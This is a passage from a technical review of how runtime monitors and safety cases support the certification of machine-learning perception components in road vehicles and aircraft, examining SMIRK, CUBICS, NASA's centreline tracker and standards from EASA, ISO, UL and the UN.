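The hazard analysis found two dangers. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. Borg and colleagues turned these dangers into numerical requirements, including the following.

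| What they limit | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% |
| False detections within 80 metres | At most 0.1% per image |
| Misses in a row of five images, within 80 metres | At most one, in 99% of such rows |
| Position error within 80 metres | At most 50 centimetres |
| Processing speed | At least ten images a second |

The limit on rows of five images is stricter than it looks. If a network missed 7 per cent of pedestrians at random, about 4 per cent of the rows would contain two or more misses, four times the number allowed. It is also more relevant to braking, because a single missed image causes a delay of only a tenth of a second.

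SMIRK's anomaly detector has the opposite task to the lidar monitor, because it can only cancel braking. A false alarm leaves a pedestrian unprotected, and one is enough, because SMIRK keeps rejecting an object after rejecting it once. The detector might well reject the pedestrian with the cardboard for looking unusual, even if the first network had recognised the person. The design makes sense for an attentive driver, who can brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot stop the car from braking by mistake. In a driverless car, nobody could brake for a pedestrian the system missed.

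The detector is also switched off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable. The requirement to find pedestrians remains assigned entirely to the learned component, as Skoglund and colleagues' rule implies.

The tests combined factors such as distance, speed and the pedestrian's appearance. Borg and colleagues selected 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations with pedestrians and 13 of the 324 with other objects, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent. Testing pairs is an efficient way to find faults that depend on one or two conditions, but it can miss a fault that needs three at once. It also can't show how often faults would occur on real roads.

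SMIRK's design domain is limited to clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its safety case still needed 34 items of evidence and documentation, and a safety case for a car driving in a city would need far more.

### Updating the argument with operating data

A safety case can become out of date when the streets, the weather or the software change. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to update it from operating data. They divide the design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keep a separate estimate of the component's performance in each. After *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, the estimated success rate is

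(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The added numbers represent the absence of prior knowledge, and they matter less as data accumulate. If the car estimates an 80 per cent probability of rain, CUBICS adds 0.8 to the rain count and 0.2 to the no-rain count.

Herd and colleagues tried this with an object detector on 10,000 images from a public driving dataset. The table gives some of the results for detecting people.

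| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 |

The poor result in fog is not visible in the overall figure of 0.65. The fog result comes from only 22 people, so the true share could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.44. Engineers can exclude fog from the design domain or collect more data in fog. The separate estimates also help when a fleet moves to a foggier city, because engineers can give fog more weight without starting again.

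The method depends on assigning each observation to the right situation. By the formula above, if 1 per cent of the clear daytime results were wrongly assigned to fog, the estimate for fog would double to about 0.51. This error is dangerous in a safety case because it makes the network look better in fog than it is, although Herd and colleagues treat such errors mainly as a loss of detail.

Monitors can supply some of the operating data, since every justified alarm records a fault of the network. But when the network and the monitor both miss a pedestrian, neither records the failure. Developers therefore can't use the monitor's log alone to test the premise that the two rarely fail together. People also have to label a sample of recorded drives, including those without alarms. Herd and colleagues have so far applied CUBICS only to individual components, and leave combining several components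 to future work.

Few developers seem to have such a process in place. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and finds that current methods rarely connect signals from running systems to the evidence needed for compliance.

### Adding a monitor to the argument

In a modular safety case, each component has its own part of the argument, with a *contract* that states what the component assumes and what it guarantees. The lidar monitor might assume clear air and a working sensor, and guarantee to report every obstacle above a certain size within a certain distance. The rest of the argument relies only on the contract, so engineers can add a monitor without rewriting the whole argument. The table shows what would change if they added a monitor for objects that the network puts in the wrong position.

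| Premise | What the new monitor changes |
|---|---|
| The dangerous classes are known | Nothing, if the hazard analysis already included wrong positions |
| The monitor detects the fault in time | A new claim for the new monitor, while the lidar proof still holds if its inputs and computing time are unchanged |
| The protective action is safe | A new claim, a check for conflicts with existing actions, and a new total for false alarms |
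| The network and monitors rarely fail together | New joint tests on images where the network misplaces an object |
| Unmonitored failures are rare enough | A lower rate to justify, because one class has moved out of this group |

In the plant described by Winther and Fredriksen, engineers only had to show that the additions could not affect the safety function. The car needs more work because its monitors share the brakes and perhaps also a sensor. If both monitors use the same lidar, a lidar failure disables both. Two separate contracts that each assume a working lidar would not reveal this, so someone has to compare the contracts' assumptions.

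Retraining the network affects more of the argument than adding a monitor does, because engineers must remeasure joint failures and unmonitored faults. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating contracts as versioned documents that change along with the model, its training data and operational evidence. Engineers could then find every claim that still relies on measurements of the old network.

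## What do certification rules accept?

The usual certification benefit of a monitor for one class of fault is *credit*, which means that engineers may develop the monitored component less rigorously than its dangers would otherwise demand. Older standards for software and electronics give this credit for one dangerous outcome at a time. The guidance for machine learning is more cautious, and much of it is still in draft as of December 2026.

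| Document | Field | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and ARP4754 | Aircraft software and systems | Standards that authorities accept as a way to comply |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Machine learning in aviation | Guidance, not binding |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | The same, with more kinds of AI | Draft of June 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | The same | Draft rules of November 2025 |
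| FAA roadmap on AI safety assurance | The same, in the United States | Statement of principles, not binding |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | The same | Draft standard |
| ASTM F3269 | Runtime assurance for aircraft | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Road vehicles | Voluntary, though carmakers often require some of them from suppliers |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping | Binding for approvals in countries that apply it |
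| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Technical report without requirements |
| EU AI Act | AI in general | Law, but it reaches cars and aircraft through their own sector rules |

### Credit in conventional avionics

Aviation grades software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A for a catastrophe to level D for a minor effect. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, if a monitor guards against a particular dangerous outcome, the function it monitors may drop to the level required if that function simply stopped working.

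Suppose software steers an aircraft along a runway. Leaving the runway could be catastrophic, while an unplanned stop is only a nuisance. If a monitor reliably stops the aircraft before it reaches the edge, the steering software no longer needs level A. The monitor needs it instead, because it now has to prevent a steering error from becoming catastrophic. Engineers also have to show that the monitor detects the intended faults under all the necessary conditions, and that no single fault can make both the steering software and the monitor fail.

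ARP4754, the standard for whole aircraft systems, limits how far engineers can lower a part's assurance level. If a catastrophe can occur only when two independent parts both fail, engineers may develop one at level A and the other at level C or higher, or both at level B.

To earn this credit for an outcome, a monitor must cover every cause of that outcome, but it need not cover other dangers. A monitor that measures the aircraft's distance from the centreline can earn the credit, because any fault that steers the aircraft towards the edge of the runway will show up in that distance. A monitor that detects only dirt on the camera lens makes the aircraft safer, but it cannot earn the credit and so leaves the required level unchanged, because the software could still steer the aircraft off the runway for another reason and nothing would stop it.

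### EASA's limits on learned components

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. In the paper, an *AI/ML constituent* includes the learned model and the conventional code that prepares its input and processes its output. For models trained on labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only constituents with no item at level A or B. Models trained without labels may not go above level D.

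EASA adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". An output check inside the constituent therefore cannot lower the assurance level of the network in the same constituent. EASA says it will revisit this limit once it has more experience.

It is less clear what a monitor outside the constituent can achieve. EASA lets engineers allocate levels down to the constituent using the ordinary system standards, including ARP4754. Under those standards, a conventional monitor at level A could accompany a learned constituent at level C, which is just within EASA's ceiling, whereas the alternative of two parts at level B would exceed it. This seems the natural reading, but EASA does not say so explicitly, and an applicant would be wise to confirm it with the agency before building anything.

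Monitors can also earn a second kind of credit, as part of what EASA calls *safety risk mitigation*. EASA expects that some applicants will be unable to meet all its objectives for explaining a network and assuring its training. These applicants may add mitigation, for example a monitor on the network's output and a traditional backup system that takes over. The mitigation can make up for gaps in those two groups of objectives, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics.

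EASA sets no coverage figure for such a monitor, but the protection must be proportionate to the remaining risk. A monitor for one fault class could fill a gap in the evidence about that class. If the applicant also lacks evidence that the network reads runway signs correctly, a monitor for obstacles will not fill that gap.

The monitor may use machine learning in at least one role. For camera images, EASA suggests an out-of-distribution detector to recognise inputs outside the design domain. Such detectors are often trained, and a trained one would presumably need its own evidence about data and training. By contrast, EASA describes the backup as traditional. EASA may also require the mitigation to be independent of the network.

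The concept paper is less specific about changes, saying only that new criteria may be needed to classify a change to an approved design that contains AI. It does ask organisations to keep collecting operating data and to correct any problems the data reveal, so the evidence behind a monitor would also have to be kept up to date.

EASA (2026) was stricter about coverage in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, although it was discussing tools that organisations use on the ground. An AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification if people rely on the output without such verification. A partial check would not meet the condition for exemption.

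### What the drafts would change

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the public had three months to comment.

The draft also starts with limits on criticality. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that safety-related systems may not learn during operation. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. This suits monitors because engineers can test each one against a fixed network.

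The same article quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. The association wants AI on aircraft to meet the same standards as any other system, and it warns against rules that give AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. Pilots have an interest in the matter, but the demand for equal standards is reasonable. It is also compatible with giving credit for monitors, since conventional software already receives that credit.

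NPA 2025-07 will not by itself change the rules for a particular aircraft. A second notice is meant to connect the general framework to existing regulations, and Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* gave 2026 as its expected date. EASA's September paper lists NPA 2025-07 among the agency's recent work but does not list the second notice. EASA includes regulations on pilot licences, air traffic management and aerodromes among those the rulemaking task affects.

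Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper appeared on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) says the issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and *Level 3* applications, in which the machine acts with a person present only remotely or not at all.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the draft, reports two ideas that could matter for monitors. The first is an independent oversight system that replaces a watchful human. The second would let an applicant lower the assurance level by one step if the AI clearly makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic outcomes. If the final text keeps the second idea, the reduction would depend on the safety benefit of the whole system. A monitor could help show that benefit, but including one would not be enough to qualify.

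The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites ED-324 as a text in open consultation in 2025. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026) still describes the standard as forthcoming, under the number AS6983.

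The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published less detail than EASA. Its 2024 roadmap separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposes starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap consists of principles, so a developer cannot tell from it how much a monitor would reduce the requirements on a network. The FAA was in the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07, which may keep the two authorities' approaches from differing greatly.

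### The voluntary standard for runtime assurance

ASTM F3269 gives runtime monitors more certification credit than any other aviation document. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes it as a Simplex design in which the AI component's output counts as unassured even when its inputs are trustworthy.

Under this scheme, the network needs little assurance for dangers that the monitor and fallback already control. The monitor is conventional software that engineers certify separately, so a trained monitor would not fit the scheme as described. Developers can replace the network without recertifying the monitor if the monitor's assumptions still hold. The scheme also needs a working fallback, which many perception tasks lack.

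F3269 is voluntary. An applicant who follows it must still persuade the authority that the design suits a particular aircraft, and EASA's ceiling on levels would still apply.

### A table that corrects every known error

Christensen and colleagues studied a design that meets the strictest possible demand on coverage. Their network advises a pilot how to turn, climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Engineers had already computed the correct advice as a huge table, using a decision model. The network only compresses this table, because even a heavily reduced version takes more than two gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory.

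The *Safety Net* works as follows:

1. Engineers run the network on every entry in the table.
2. They store the correct advice for each entry that the network gets wrong.
3. In flight, the system first looks for the current situation among the stored entries. If it is there, the system returns the stored advice, and otherwise it asks the network.

If the network is right on 97 per cent of a million entries, the system stores the other 30,000, so its output matches the original table on every entry. In the researchers' tests on simplified versions of the problem, the horizontal system shrank almost a thousandfold and the vertical one more than tenfold.

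The fault class here is every wrong answer, and the net covers all of it. This is possible only because the table is the specification. No table lists the correct objects for every street scene.

The guarantee also applies only at the table's grid points. An earlier version of the method used formal verification to cover whole regions between them, but only for a reduced problem with fixed speeds. Retraining the network makes the stored corrections obsolete, so engineers have to repeat the first two steps.

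Even so, EASA's ceiling might rule out the design. The researchers say that wrong advice could lead to a catastrophic emergency, which would normally place the function above level C. They cite work by others showing that machine learning is compatible with ordinary development processes up to level C in selected cases, such as reading runway signs, but this compatibility does not amount to approval.

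### NASA's runway centreline tracker

NASA's centreline tracker shows how a monitored network fits EASA's objectives. It steers an uninhabited aircraft along a runway at low speed. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer. The researchers used a flight simulator rather than a real aircraft.

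*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) adds a monitor and a switch modelled on ASTM F3269. If the monitor finds a violation, the switch can replace the network with dead reckoning, which estimates the position from earlier movement. It can also stop the aircraft and call a remote operator. Stopping is sensible if no other aircraft is about to land on the same runway.

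#### Setting the limits

The researchers chose the monitor's limits before operation using a statistical tool, which started simulated runs from different positions and headings and recorded how far the aircraft strayed. Nearly every run exceeded a limit of 30 feet from the centreline, about half exceeded 40 feet, and none exceeded a large enough limit. Runs that started left of the centreline went better than those that started on the right, which points to a weakness in the training data, the camera position or the controller.

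One of the monitor's rules concerns the heading error *h*. The researchers want an alarm if a large error lasts more than ten seconds, and they write the rule as

G((|*h*| > 10°) U[0, 9 s] (|*h*| ≤ 8°))

G means "always" and U means "until". As printed, the rule does something else. Suppose that the aircraft is 12 degrees off and corrects itself smoothly. When the error passes through 9 degrees, it is neither above 10 nor at most 8, so the rule is broken and the monitor raises an alarm during a perfectly good correction. A version that matches the description would be

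G(|*h*| > 10° ⇒ F[0, 10 s](|*h*| ≤ 8°))

where F means "at some point in the interval". The slip is easy to repair, but checking the monitor's code against the rule would not reveal it.

Ten seconds is also a long time on a runway. An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees off the line would drift about 8.7 metres (29 feet) sideways before the alarm.

#### Which objectives the monitor meets

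He and Schumann list 19 EASA objectives that matter for the tracker. The table groups them and adds what the monitor can contribute to each group.

| Objectives | Number | Contribution of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Describe and classify the system and its use | 4 | Little, though it can check some of the stated operating conditions |
| Assess safety and define performance measures | 2 | It is part of the design under assessment |
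| Collect, label and check data | 3 | None |
| Train the network and evaluate it | 8 | None directly |
| Mitigate the remaining risk | 2 | The monitor and fallback are the main evidence |

The monitor is the main way to address only two of the 19. The statistical tool can help with most of the others, but that analysis is done before operation, and the applicant would need it with or without a monitor. This fairly represents what EASA's approach means for a retrofit, where adding the monitor is a small part of the paperwork.

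The mapping is flawed because it uses EASA's 2021 guidance for Level 1 applications, and He and Schumann explain Level 1 with the scale for driving automation. In EASA's guidance, Level 1 means the machine assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries out all the actions. An aircraft that steers itself seems to belong in Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely a person supervises it. Issue 2 of the guidance has since added Level 2, but only the draft Issue 03 covers Level 3.

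#### Dirt on the lens

He and colleagues chose a camera partly blocked by dirt or an insect as their fault case. This fault class is defined by its cause, so detecting it would not lower the network's assurance level under the conventional rules. Detecting it could support the second kind of credit if the applicant had no other evidence that the network tolerates a dirty lens.

A limit on the distance from the centreline directly covers the dangerous outcome and could earn more certification credit. But like a Simplex monitor, it fails if it relies on a wrong estimate from the network being monitored. The design can accept data from other trustworthy sensors, and a claim for a lower assurance level would depend on them.

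In the 2024 version, the aircraft carries two networks. If one performs badly in the current conditions, the monitor can switch to the other before resorting to the fallback. He and Schumann say that the monitor provides assurance that the second network performs safely. This claim is too strong if the assurance rests on simulated runs. Those runs show where the network usually performs well, but a new kind of image could mislead both networks. The second network improves availability, but safety still depends on the fallback.

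Changing either network means rerunning the analysis, because the monitor's limits and switching rules come from its results. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so 1,000 runs would take 50 hours on one simulator. Repeating that for every release is practical, unlike regenerating most evidence in aviation.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 grades each safety requirement for a car from integrity level A to D. Here D is the strictest, the reverse of the order in aviation. Below A is *QM*, ordinary quality management without special safety measures. Engineers may split a requirement between two independent parts, which lowers the level of at least one of them:

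| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

Each part must be able to fulfil the requirement alone, and engineers have to rule out shared causes of failure. When one part is a safety mechanism, such as a monitor, it should get the higher of the two levels. The targets for random hardware failures do not change.

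Suppose a level D requirement is to detect every obstacle in the car's path in time to stop. With a lidar monitor at level D, the network could drop to QM for that requirement. But the monitor has to fulfil the requirement alone, which it cannot do in fog. The engineers would have to restrict the requirement to clear air and keep the car out of fog.

A larger obstacle is that the same network also reads traffic lights. If that requirement is also at level D and has no monitor, the network still has to meet level D. ISO 26262 allows parts with different levels to coexist only if the lower-level part cannot interfere with the higher-level one, and engineers cannot separate parts of a single trained network in this way. The first monitor therefore makes the car safer but saves little certification work until every strict requirement on the network has a monitor, or developers split the network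 in two.

ISO 26262 also concerns malfunctions, but a network that misses a pedestrian may be working exactly as its developers trained it. ISO 21448 covers such performance limits. It has no integrity levels to split. Engineers instead compare the remaining risk with a target, and each monitor, whether the first or the tenth, gets credit for the harm it prevents. This suits partial monitors better than any scheme of levels.

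| Document | Credit for a monitor | Coverage it needs | May the monitor be trained? | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A lower level for the other part | The whole requirement | No explicit ban, but the methods assume conventional software | Analyse the impact and repeat the affected work |
| ISO 21448 | A lower remaining risk | No minimum | Yes, with evidence on its own limits | Evaluate the risk again |
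| ISO/PAS 8800 | Part of a safety requirement can move from the network to the monitor | Whatever that part demands | Yes, with its own AI safety evidence | Reassess the AI system |
| UL 4600 | As much as the safety case can justify | No minimum, but the gaps need their own argument | Yes, if the safety case supports it | Update the safety case |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | None stated | The vehicle must meet every requirement | No specific rule | Tell the approval authority, which may demand new tests |

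UN Regulation No. 157 is the only binding document in this table. It covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, at speeds up to 130 km/h since a 2022 amendment. An approved car has to detect its own failures, prompt the driver to take over and stop safely if the driver does not respond. Technical experts examine the manufacturer's safety concept as a whole. A monitor can help the car pass, but it does not exempt the network from any requirement.

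A second UN regulation, No. 156, governs software updates. Manufacturers must determine whether an update affects an approved function before they install it, so a retrained network or a new monitor threshold could require extending the approval. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for a vote in June 2026, relies on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. Manufacturers would have more room to argue for individual monitors under this approach than under fixed technical requirements.

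### Rules across sectors

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives the clearest credit for a separate safety function. Engineers may treat a machine's control system as having no safety role if the protection is independent of it. They must then assume that the controller fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, however reliable it seems. The safety function must reduce that rate to a tolerable level.

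This applies to each hazard separately. In the invented example from earlier sections, missed objects caused 60 dangerous failures per million hours. A safety function at integrity level 2 fails on at most one demand in 100, so it would reduce those 60 failures to at most 0.6. It would not reduce the other 40, and each hazard among them would need its own safety function or some other justification.

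A trained safety function is much harder to certify under IEC 61508, whose tables advise against AI for fault correction at integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more open to AI. It classifies uses of AI by their connection to the safety function. AI inside the function raises the most questions, while AI outside it may only trigger the function more often. A related specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

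The EU AI Act adds duties and does not reduce them for systems that have a monitor. It requires risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness for high-risk systems, and names backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. A trained monitor could also fall under these rules, because the Act defines a safety component partly by whether it fulfils a safety function. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment.

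Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but legislators have to take them into account when writing the sector rules, which is the reason for NPA 2025-07. For other products, the high-risk rules were never due to apply before August 2027. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, deals with trained monitors more directly. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

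### Has anyone obtained an approval this way?

We found no approval in which an authority accepted a learned component because of a monitor for a single fault class. EASA's September 2026 paper describes the agency's guidance, research and rulemaking but mentions no approved product of this kind. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the paper is not a register of approvals and manufacturers keep most certification files confidential. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so there are no federal approvals of driving networks to search.

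Some approved systems resemble monitors for a single fault class. Authorities approve automatic emergency braking, which protects against one kind of danger, but it assists a human driver and does not lower the requirements for any neural network. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system likewise assists a pilot, and it is a military system outside civil certification.

Factories and warehouses have come closest to putting this idea into practice. A driverless truck typically carries a certified laser scanner that stops it when a person enters a zone ahead. ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for these trucks, sets a strict reliability grade for detecting people. The navigation software can stay outside that safety function, whether or not it contains a neural network. The manufacturer usually declares conformity without an authority's approval. The arrangement works because the truck is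 slow and can stop almost anywhere.

Civil aviation may take much longer. In Halldale's article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, says that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that act under human oversight, and none before 2050 for those that act without it. The centreline tracker would fall into one of these groups. AI is developing much faster than that, but an authority also needs finished rules and operating experience. EASA has said it will not relax its limits on assurance levels until it has that experience.
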